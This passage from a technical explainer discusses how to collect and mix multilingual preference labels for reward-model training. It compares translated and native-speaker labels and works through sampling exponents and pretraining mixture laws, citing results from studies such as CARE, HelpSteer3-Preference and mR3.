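Swahili gained less than three points, probably because choosing among ten answers helps little if all ten are poor. Longer answers may explain part of the gains. In the main experiment, on English and four other European languages, correcting for length cut the average gain from 12.7 points to 6.0. The study doesn't report length-corrected gains for Thai, Bengali or Swahili.

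A developer can also ask a separate model to judge answers directly, but should first compare its labels with those of native speakers. For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs of answers. Agreement with the model judge was about the same in all three languages (Cohen's kappa of 0.63 to 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The person and the model chose opposite winners in only 6.8% of cases, and most other disagreements were about whether to call a tie.

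In Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia, model judges failed to recognise good language. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), native speakers gave the language of a small GPT-2 model 2.33 and that of a much larger Russian model 3.82, while the model judges gave them 2.66 and 2.56. Across the texts, the correlation between the speakers' and the judges' language scores was only 0.16, which could be due to chance. A stronger judge might do better than these small open models, and a hundred native judgements would be a cheap way to find out.

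### Ranking translated comparisons together with English ones

Even ordinary translated comparisons can do harm in a language that the chatbot knows badly. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Language Chain in Alignment*, had GPT-5 translate 3,000 English comparisons into each of five languages and trained on 90% of them. Their method, cross-lingual ranking preference optimisation, gives the chatbot a prompt in the target language and four answers in a fixed order:

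1. the better answer in the target language,
2. the better answer in English,
3. the worse answer in the target language,
4. the worse answer in English.

The loss on each pair of answers has the same form as a reward model's, but it gives more weight to mistakes that disturb the ranking more. Ranking the good answer in the target language above its English equivalent also teaches the chatbot to reply in the user's language.

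The table compares this with DPO on the same data. Each figure is the share of 805 translated prompts, corrected for response length, on which GPT-5 preferred the trained chatbot's response to that of the same chatbot without preference training.

| Chatbot | Korean, DPO | Korean, ranking | Swahili, DPO | Swahili, ranking | Bengali, DPO | Bengali, ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.3% | 63.0% | 38.6% | 44.1% | 34.9% | 37.5% |
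| Llama 3 8B | 65.0% | 68.5% | 46.2% | 61.8% | 34.8% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 62.9% | 28.0% | 50.8% | 24.6% | 48.7% |

DPO helped in Korean but made every chatbot worse in Swahili and Bengali. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the chatbots' weak grasp of those languages, which makes preference training unstable. Ranking fixed this for Llama 3 and returned Mistral to roughly its original performance. These are old base models, and newer ones with better Swahili might not need ranking. A developer who uses translated comparisons in a low-resource language should at least check that the trained model outperforms the same model without preference training.

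The language of the prompt also matters in mixed-language comparisons. *CroCo* (Zhang et al.) reports the best results when the prompt is in the language of the preferred answer. Using the language of the rejected answer instead lowered the score in French by 4.7 points.

### Direct comparisons with native labels

None of these experiments included native labels, so they can't show what the substitutes miss. *CARE* comes closest to showing this. Native speakers of Arabic, Chinese and Japanese rated answers to questions about culture from 1 to 10, and the best and worst answers to each question formed a comparison. The team trained four chatbots of 7 to 9 billion parameters on these comparisons or on general ones, and GPT-4o scored their answers to 150 held-out cultural questions per language. GPT-4o's scores correlated closely with native speakers' ratings (0.93).

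The table averages the published DPO results over the four chatbots.

| Training data | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.84 | 5.27 | 3.46 |
| UltraFeedback, translated | 4.18 | 5.35 | – |
| OpenOrca, translated | 3.99 | 5.11 | 3.25 |
| HelpSteer3, human labels on general prompts | – | 5.03 | 3.42 |
| *CARE*, native labels on cultural prompts | 4.29 | 5.75 | 3.68 |

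*CARE* did best in all three languages, although it had only 757 Japanese comparisons and OpenOrca had 12,900. In Arabic, translated UltraFeedback produced three quarters of *CARE*'s gain with about three times as many comparisons. In Chinese, it produced a sixth of *CARE*'s gain with almost the same number of comparisons.

The native labels may not be the main reason for *CARE*'s gains. HelpSteer3 also has human labels, but on general prompts, and it did not improve the average in either language. This suggests that the choice of prompts matters at least as much as who labels them, although HelpSteer3's sets were smaller, with about 1,100 Chinese comparisons and 200 Japanese ones. The test questions also came from the same collection as *CARE*'s training questions. A clean experiment would have native speakers relabel a set of translated comparisons and train one reward model on each set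 of labels. No such experiment appears to have been published.

An older comparison found almost no difference. In *SambaLingo*, Csaki, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one Russian chatbot on machine-translated UltraFeedback and another on human-written data from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. The chatbot trained on translated data won 50.5% of the time. The researchers warn that the two datasets also differed in variety and quality, so the result shows only that a decent chatbot in a widely used language doesn't require human-written data.

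Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *M-Prometheus*, isolate the damage from translation more closely. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter judge model on feedback in three non-English languages. For one version, they translated English feedback examples. For the other, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the prompts and answers directly in each language. Neither dataset involved native speakers.

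On a test written mostly by native speakers, the directly written data gave an accuracy of 64.8% and the translated data 62.8%. On the translated *M-RewardBench*, the directly written data gave 76.9% and the translated data 78.2%. Using translated data seems to lose little accuracy in these languages. But each kind of data did better on the test that resembled it, so choosing between them with a translated test will favour translated data.

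### Where native judgement changes the answer

The value of native labels depends on the kind of prompt. In *CARE*, the gain averaged across all chatbots and languages was 0.58 points on everyday habits that locals take for granted, 0.51 on opinions and 0.38 on social norms. It was about 0.3 on questions about particular people, places or foods and 0.17 on proverbs and slang. Each category had only 30 test questions per language, so the exact order is uncertain.

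Questions about foods and proverbs depend on facts the chatbot may never have learned, and preference labels supply few facts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.63 on the Japanese questions. Training on the *CARE* comparisons raised this to 3.11, while a version with much more training on Japanese text scored 5.69. If all the candidate answers to a question are wrong, the developer needs more training text or a better base model rather than more labels.

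*Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on ten cultures by having them pick the best of four answers to each prompt. All the models did consistently well on safety, while questions about values were hardest and gave the most uneven results. Translated safety labels are therefore a reasonable choice in widely used languages, but not in a language like Santali, where Ghosal and colleagues found that reward models failed on safety.

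The same team used 17 reward models to train chatbots. Accuracy on the new benchmark explained more than 60% of the variation in the chatbots' results on cultural tasks, compared with less than 10% for accuracy on *M-RewardBench*. The new benchmark probably still understates differences in taste, because its rejected answers come from models that were given facts about the wrong culture and its questions about values are translated from an English survey.

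Native annotators can't express a preference if neither answer they are shown satisfies it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between professionally translated answers to everyday prompts. In every country, some preferred answers that stressed religion and tradition, and others preferred secular ones. Models rarely wrote traditional answers. Among four answers sampled from the same model in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time on average. Asking a model to write four answers that represent diverse values raised this to 60%. Changing the request costs almost nothing, so a developer should ask for diverse answers before paying for native labels on such prompts.

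Because people within each country disagree widely, one native speaker does not represent a culture. On questions of religion or family, it's better to spread the labels over many annotators than to collect hundreds from two or three.

### Spending native labels where they matter most

Let *w_g* be the share of users' prompts in category *g*, and *d_g* the share of comparisons in that category on which most speakers of the target language prefer a different answer than English speakers do. A reward model that learns perfectly from translated labels will still be wrong on a share *d_g* of these comparisons.

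Suppose that *n_g* native labels reduce these errors along the same kind of curve as before:

$$\text{remaining errors}=\sum_g w_g\,d_g\left(1+\frac{n_g}{k}\right)^{-b}$$

The gain from the next native label in a category is then:

$$\frac{b\,w_g\,d_g}{k}\left(1+\frac{n_g}{k}\right)^{-(1+b)}$$

Before any purchase, the gain from a label in category *g* is proportional to *w_g* × *d_g*. As in the split between languages, the first labels should go to the category with the largest gain, and other categories should receive labels once that gain has fallen to the level of theirs.

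The earlier test of whether two communities agree also estimates *d_g*. Native speakers judge a sample of translated comparisons. The estimate is (*r* − *A*)/(2*r* − 1), where *A* is how often their majority agrees with the translated label and *r* is how often it would agree if both groups had the same preferences.

If each of the two labels is a majority vote of three annotators and is right 87% of the time, *r* is 77%. The table applies this to a made-up purchase of 1,000 native labels, with *k* = 100 and *b* = 0.3.

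| Kind of prompt | Share of prompts | Agreement with translated labels | Different preference | Errors, in points | Native labels under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | 30% | 77% | 1% | 0.3 | 0 |
| General knowledge and advice | 40% | 74% | 6% | 2.4 | 220 |
| Tone and wording | 20% | 66% | 21% | 4.2 | 395 |
| Family, manners and religion | 10% | 55% | 41% | 4.1 | 385 |

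The rule reduces the errors from 11.0 points to 7.1. Dividing the labels in proportion to users' prompts would reduce them only to 8.0, because 300 labels would go to mathematics and code, where translated labels are already almost always right.

With 100 comparisons in a category, the estimate of *d_g* has a margin of about 17 points either way, which is enough to single out family, manners and religion in this example but not to rank the other three categories reliably. The developer can save money by including some translated English comparisons in the native test set, so that the same judgements serve both purposes. *r* should be based on how often speakers agree in that category, because otherwise ordinary disagreement about religion, for example, will look like a difference between cultures.

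Sorting prompts into categories is cheaper than judging answers. For *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three native speakers marked each of 100 test questions per language, in five languages, as culturally sensitive or not. They generally agreed, and GPT-5.2 also labeled the questions. Searching for words such as "wedding" or "prayer" would be cheaper still, but would miss many cases. For example, *CRISP* (2026) covers prompts that never mention the cultural norm that applies, such as how directly to refuse a boss's invitation.

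Labels can also be translated from languages other than English. In *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026) trained a system to choose the language in which a chatbot answers each practice question, based on the question's topic and region. They argue that languages spoken in a region are often best for questions about it. By the same reasoning, a developer could have Japanese speakers label comparisons about Japanese funerals and then translate the labeled comparisons into Korean and Swahili. For Korean and Swahili speakers who want to know what is customary in Japan, those translated labels may be better than native ones.

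## Mixing languages when the reward model is trained

After the labels are collected, the developer can still change the mixing ratio by repeating comparisons from a small language or dropping some from a large one.

### Resampling the labels

The usual rule sets the training share of language *l* from its number of comparisons, *n_l*, and an adjustable exponent:

$$p_l=\frac{n_l^{\alpha}}{\sum_k n_k^{\alpha}}$$

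With α at 1, each language has the same share of training as it has of the data. With α at 0, all languages have equal shares. For pretraining, He, Benhaim and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, call 0.5 the common choice. (Some researchers write α as 1/*T* and call *T* the sampling temperature, so an α of 0.5 is a temperature of 2.)

Suppose a developer has 8,000 comparisons in Spanish, 1,000 in Korean and 100 in Swahili. Training lasts for 9,100 examples, enough to use every comparison once when α is 1.

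| α | Spanish share | Korean share | Swahili share | Uses of each Spanish comparison | Uses of each Korean comparison | Uses of each Swahili comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 68.2% | 24.1% | 7.6% | 0.8 | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.4 | 3.0 | 30.3 |

With equal shares, each Swahili comparison is used about 30 times, while almost 5,000 of the Spanish comparisons that the developer paid for go unused. If the rule also covered a large English dataset of 100,000 comparisons, English would take up 71% of training with α at 0.5. It is simpler to hold the number of English examples fixed, as Shimabucoro and colleagues did, and apply the rule to the other languages.

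### Overfitting and interference

Wang and colleagues train their score-based reward models for only one pass through the data, because models trained with this kind of loss overfit after that, improving on the training comparisons but getting worse on new ones.

Label noise is one reason. By the earlier estimate, about 13 of the 100 Swahili labels are wrong even if each is the majority of three votes. Suppose the model has learned to give the better answer an 87% chance in every comparison. The 87 correct labels then push the better answers' scores up relative to the worse ones with a total force of 87 × 0.13, and the 13 wrong labels push them down with an equal force of 13 × 0.87. After that, the model can lower its loss on these comparisons only by memorising which labels are wrong.

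*ATLAS*, the study of multilingual pretraining, has a formula for the declining value of repeated text. If training draws *D* examples from *U* distinct ones, and *D* is larger than *U*, they are worth this many distinct examples:

$$S(D;U)=U\left[1+\frac{1-e^{-\lambda(D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right]$$

The constant λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With a made-up λ of 0.5, the 100 Swahili comparisons are worth 290 when the model trains on each one 6.9 times and 300 when it trains on each one 30.3 times. Going from an α of 0.5 to equal shares would therefore add almost nothing in Swahili. For reward models, the formula overestimates the value of repetition because its curve flattens but never falls, so it cannot describe overfitting.

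A larger share for one language can also harm the others, an effect called interference, because all of them use the same weights. *ATLAS* measured this by comparing models trained half on one language and half on another with models trained on one language alone. On its scale, 0 means that the second language neither helps nor hurts. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. How much one language helped another was also almost uncorrelated with how much it was helped in return (a correlation of −0.11).

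This problem is smaller in larger models. *ATLAS* estimates that a model 1.4 times as large can cover four times as many languages without getting worse in any of them, and that it needs about a third less data per language. A reward model also starts from a model already trained on the languages, so limited capacity is probably a minor problem. Conflicting labels could be a bigger one. If Spanish annotators like long answers and Korean annotators like short ones, training on both pulls the same weights in opposite directions.

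### English and multilingual labels in HelpSteer3-Preference

The most direct evidence on mixing preference labels comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference*. It has 40,476 comparisons: 18,638 on general topics, 4,918 on science and engineering, 8,857 on code, and 8,063 in 13 languages other than English. Those languages follow the traffic in ShareGPT. Chinese makes up 30.2% of the multilingual part, Korean 10.4%, French and Spanish 10.1% each, Japanese 7.0%, German 6.2%, Russian 6.0%, Portuguese 5.6%, Italian 5.2%, Vietnamese and Dutch 2.4% each, Polish 2.2%, and Indonesian 2.1%.

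That leaves Indonesian with about 170 comparisons, or 0.4% of the dataset. Setting α to 0.5 across all 14 languages would raise its share to 2.7% and cut English from 80% to 38%, but the model would train on each Indonesian comparison 6.5 times.

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English comparisons, one on the multilingual ones and one on all of them. They also trained three generative reward models, which write a critique before giving a score. Both tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, are in English. RM-Bench covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and JudgeBench tests whether a model can identify the correct answer out of two.

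| Type of reward model | Training data | RM-Bench, overall | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | English | 79.9% | 92.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Score only | Multilingual | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| Score only | Everything | 78.5% | 89.4% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| Generative | English | 82.8% | 90.5% | 72.1% | 73.4% |
| Generative | Multilingual | 84.2% | 90.7% | 75.1% | 72.3% |
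| Generative | Everything | 82.7% | 91.2% | 71.2% | 75.1% |

Surprisingly, a reward model trained on 8,063 comparisons in other languages was better at judging English answers than one trained on 32,413 comparisons in English. RM-Bench's definition of difficulty explains this result. A comparison is easy if the correct answer is longer or more elaborately formatted than the wrong one, and hard if the wrong answer is.

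When both answers were short, the English-trained and multilingual score-only models did equally well (84.6% and 84.7%). When the wrong answer was long and the correct one short, the English-trained model fell to 59.8% and the multilingual one only to 78.3%. Headings, bold type and lists in the wrong answer had a smaller effect, lowering the results by 7.5 and 4.0 points respectively. So the multilingual model was no better at recognising correct answers, only less affected by length.

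The language of the labels may have little to do with this. Scale AI managed the annotators for all the English comparisons, and a company called Translated managed those for the multilingual ones. The English grades cluster around "better", while the multilingual grades cluster around a tie. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give firmer judgements, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, which made the answers closer in quality. Most of the English prompts also came from a newer collection than the multilingual ones. Language, vendor and prompts changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

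The firmer grades also change the mixture, because Wang and colleagues weight each comparison by the strength of the preference. If the average strength were 2 in English and 1.5 elsewhere, the multilingual comparisons, which make up 20% of the data, would have 16% of the total weight. A developer who weights labels this way should calculate the mixing ratio from the weights.

Conflicting style preferences explain only part of what happened when the team combined the data. The combined model scored between the other two on easy and hard comparisons, as expected from blending two preferences about length, but its overall score was lower than either of theirs. The team tried three learning rates and evaluated several checkpoints for each model, so some of the small differences may come from those choices.

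The generative results are less clear than Wang and colleagues suggest when they write that generative models adapt better to the combined data. Combining the data helped only on JudgeBench, and on RM-Bench the model trained on everything was the weakest of the three. Its lead over the English-trained model on JudgeBench was six of 350 test comparisons. The score-only model judged 17 fewer comparisons correctly when the team added the multilingual data, which is better evidence of a real effect.

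A higher RM-Bench score did not lead to a better English chatbot either. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English-trained reward model, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one. Each chatbot was trained on prompts from its reward model's training data, so the reward model is not the only difference between them.

### Testing the same mixtures in other languages

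These results don't show whether multilingual labels close the gap between English and other languages, because RM-Bench and JudgeBench measure accuracy only in English. A reward model that gained 2.5 points in English would get the same RM-Bench score whether it gained 10 points in Korean or none.

*mR3* tests two generative reward models from Nvidia, one English and one multilingual, on RewardBench and its translation into 23 languages. The English model scored 88.7% in English and averaged 88.3% in the other languages, while the multilingual model scored 89.6% and 89.0%. The multilingual model did a little under a point better on both, so the gap between English and the other languages stayed at about half a point. On *IndoPref*, where Indonesian speakers supplied the labels, the multilingual model did slightly worse than the English one (68.4%, compared with 69.6%).

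The gap was already too small to narrow much, at least on translated tests. *mR3* also lists 40,500 training comparisons for the multilingual model and 22,400 for the English one, so the models differ in the amount of data as well as the language mixture. Still, the multilingual score-only model's 2.5-point lead on RM-Bench is a poor reason to expect a smaller gap.

### Selecting and ordering data in 72 languages

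The models introduced in *mR3* are also generative judges, but they come from a much more deliberate selection of data. The team started with more than three million examples and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. A large model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged each example three times: with instructions and reasoning in English, with only the instructions in the example's language, and with both in that language. The team kept an example only if all three verdicts matched its label.
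2. A smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, tried each remaining example five times. The team dropped those it got right every time, which left 441,199.
3. The team kept everything that remained from the four smaller sources and favoured difficult examples from the two largest, for a total of 100,000.

Only about 36,000 of these are preference comparisons. Half of the set is safety judgements, and most of the rest is exam questions. The set covers 72 languages, but unevenly. The eight languages with the most resources supply 61% of the examples, while the 22 with the fewest have 34 examples between them. Most of those 22 have only one or two examples, too few to make a useful training set whatever exponent is used.

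The first filter is risky for native labels because it removes comparisons where speakers' real preferences differ from GPT-OSS-120B's judgments, along with those that are mislabelled. Together, the filters removed 59% of the comparisons from *HelpSteer3-Preference* and 83% of those from Chatbot Arena. Some were removed for being too easy, and the published counts are not broken down by reason. A developer who buys native labels to correct an English-centred judge shouldn't use such a judge to filter them.

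The next table compares these models with R3, an earlier family of judges that the same lead researcher trained only on English examples. The English gap is the RewardBench score minus the average score on the 23 translations.

| Size of the Qwen3 base model | Gap before training | Gap after English training (R3) | Gap after multilingual training (mR3) | Other languages, before | Other languages, R3 | Other languages, mR3 |
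|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 84.5% | 84.6% | 87.6% |
| 8 billion | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 86.6% | 85.9% | 88.4% |
| 14 billion | 1.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 88.5% | 88.1% | 89.2% |

At every model size, multilingual training left a gap 0.7 to 1.3 points smaller than English training did. With the largest model, however, it did not narrow the base model's original gap. R3 had at most 14,000 training examples, so some of its disadvantage may come from the amount of data.

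*mR3* tested six training orders: random, easy to hard, hard to easy, and three versions that start with English. It defined difficulty by how often GPT-OSS-20B was right, and then by length. Easy to hard worked best, so starting with English had no benefit. But the paper compared the orders on held-out data from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, which is about 80% English, so an order that helps Swahili could easily score lower. The models also learned from written explanations, so the result may not hold for a reward model that learns only from which answer was preferred.

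### Learning the mixture during training

A developer can let the language mixture adjust during training instead of fixing it in advance. Guo and colleagues did this for a chatbot trained by generating several answers to each question. Their router keeps one table of scores for combinations of topic and language, and another for combinations of region and language. It assigns more of the answers to languages with higher scores, but always keeps some in the language of the question.

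An answer earns a reward for resembling a reference answer, but earns nothing if it is in the wrong language. Similarity scores differ systematically between language pairs even for exact translations, so the team corrects for this first. The router starts with equal scores for all languages and, at regular intervals, moves each language's score towards the average reward that language has earned. It gradually concentrates on the languages with the highest scores, but still tries every language now and then.

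The table gives the average score over five benchmarks for Qwen2.5-1.5B, which scored 28.64 before training.

| Languages of the practice answers | Average score |
|---|---|
| Question's language only | 30.42 |
| 25% question's language, the rest spread evenly | 31.36 |
| 75% question's language, 25% English | 31.78 |
| 25% question's language, 75% English | 31.89 |
| Learned by the router | 32.15 |

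A fixed mixture with plenty of English achieved 85% of the router's gain over training in one language. The router also needed careful tuning. It scored 31.48 without the equal starting scores and 31.67 without the gradual narrowing, both lower than the best fixed mixture. With Llama and Gemma models, the router beat single-language training by only 0.1 and 0.2 points.

The router from Guo and colleagues did not choose which human labels to train on. A version for reward models would pick the language of the next batch and be rewarded for how much the loss fell on held-out comparisons. The chatbot can write a new answer each time the router picks Swahili, but a reward model with 100 Swahili comparisons would have to reuse them, so the router would need a limit on repetition. Given how close the fixed mixtures came, it may not be worth building.

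### How pretraining research finds mixtures

Pretraining teams face a similar problem on a larger scale, and they usually solve it by fitting a formula to many small models. He and colleagues trained more than 100 models on 23 languages in five families. Their law for the loss in language family *i* is:

$$L_i=\frac{M_i}{p_i^{\gamma_i}}$$

Here *M_i* is the loss when the model is trained only on that family, and it falls as the model or the total amount of text grows. The family's share of the text is *p_i*, and γ_i sets how steeply the loss rises as that share shrinks. Doubling the share of the Indian languages (γ = 0.131) cuts their loss by 8.7%, while doubling the share of the Germanic languages (γ = 0.068) cuts theirs by 4.6%.

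To make all families count equally, the developer can divide each family's loss by its loss when trained alone. The best shares are then roughly proportional to γ, with about 27% for the Indian languages and 14% for the Germanic ones. The exponents barely changed with model size, so He and colleagues could find the shares with 85-million-parameter models and reuse them for a 1.2-billion-parameter model.

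The law assumes that a family's loss depends only on its own share of the training text. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *ShapleyLaw* that this assumption fails for some languages. They kept Chinese at 5% of the training text and varied the split of the rest between Japanese and Spanish. Under the law, this split should not affect the loss in Chinese, but more Japanese clearly lowered it, probably because Chinese and Japanese share many written words.

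Their alternative uses the Shapley value from game theory to credit each language for its contribution. Suppose that English comparisons alone raise reward accuracy in Korean by 6 points, Japanese comparisons alone by 5, and both together by 8. English adds 6 points if it comes first and 3 if it comes second, so its credit is the average, 4.5. Japanese adds 5 or 2, so its credit is 3.5. The credits add up to the full 8 points because the gain that either language could provide is counted only once.

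Cao and colleagues rescale these credits so that the credit of the most helpful language for each target is 1. They then replace the share *p_i* in the law with the sum of all languages' shares, each multiplied by its credit. Computing exact credits for ten languages would take 1,023 training runs, one for each combination of languages, so the team estimates them from a single run. Credits from models with 50 million and 243 million parameters were almost identical.

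*ATLAS* also models transfer between individual languages. It adds up the text in the target language, in the languages that most often accompany it and in all other languages, each with its own transfer weight and repetition discount. This sum is close to the effective number of labels in the allocation formula, but with several source languages instead of only English.

He et al. and Cao et al. each trained models on the mixtures their laws recommended. The table gives the total loss, again relative to training on each family or language alone. Lower is better. The columns are not comparable with each other because one covers five families and the other ten languages.

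| Mixture | Five families, 1.2 billion parameters | Ten languages, 243 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 5.946 | 11.985 |
| Sampling rule with α at 0.5 | 5.970 | 12.180 |
| He and colleagues' law | 5.904 | 12.153 |
| *ATLAS* | – | 12.518 |
| *ShapleyLaw* | – | 11.813 |

Each team's law did best in its own test, but beat equal shares by only 0.7% and 1.4%. In the second test, equal shares also beat both rival laws. As with dividing a labelling budget, the exact split seems to matter little near the optimum. A mixture can also score well on average while giving some languages almost no data. For one test of common sense in five languages, the mixture from Cao and colleagues was 95.7% English, with 0.1% each for German, French and Spanish. It scored 35.6%, compared with 34.3% for equal shares.

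### Whether these laws would work for preference data

Several things that hold in pretraining would also have to hold for preference comparisons, and some of them probably don't.

Giving a language a larger share of the training mix usually adds distinct text in pretraining, but it repeats the same examples more often when the set of labels is fixed. In the earlier example, going from an α of 0.5 to equal shares raises Swahili's share from 7.6% to 33.3%. With a γ of 0.1, the law from He and colleagues would predict a 14% lower loss, although the reward model would still be trained on the same 100 comparisons. The law could at most guide how to divide label purchases among languages, because a larger share of purchases does bring new labels.

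The same law predicts an infinite loss for any language with no data, but Hong and colleagues' English-trained reward models scored more than 70% in Korean without training on any Korean comparisons. A law for preference data therefore needs terms for transfer between languages, like those in *ATLAS* or *ShapleyLaw*.

It is also doubtful that the best language ratio for a small reward model will suit a large one, because the advantage of English training in Hong and colleagues' experiments nearly vanished as models grew from three to seven billion parameters. A developer can check by comparing the best ratios at two model sizes before relying on them at a third.

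The measurements would also have to be precise enough to fit a curve for each language. Pretraining teams calculate loss on huge amounts of text and can detect improvements of 1%. Reward accuracy on 500 comparisons has a margin of error of almost four percentage points, so curves fitted to such measurements for ten languages would mostly reflect noise.

Finally, choosing a mixture by its held-out loss works only if lower loss means better judgement. Cao and colleagues found that pretraining loss was a good predictor of accuracy on three language tests. But a reward model can lower its loss on held-out comparisons by learning its annotators' preference for long answers. The English-trained model from Wang and colleagues seems to have learned such a preference, and a mixture that minimised held-out loss would preserve it.

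A small direct experiment is therefore more useful than a fitted law. The developer can train three models with different random seeds at each of three α values (1, 0.7 and 0.5), and test every model on native comparisons in which the two answers have similar lengths. This takes little compute for a score-only model. Wang and colleagues needed 30 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors to train a 70-billion-parameter reward model on all their data, so nine such runs would take 270 hours, less than a tenth of the 3,264 hours for their largest generative reward model. If the differences between the three settings are no larger than those between seeds, the developer should keep α at 1, which uses every label exactly once.
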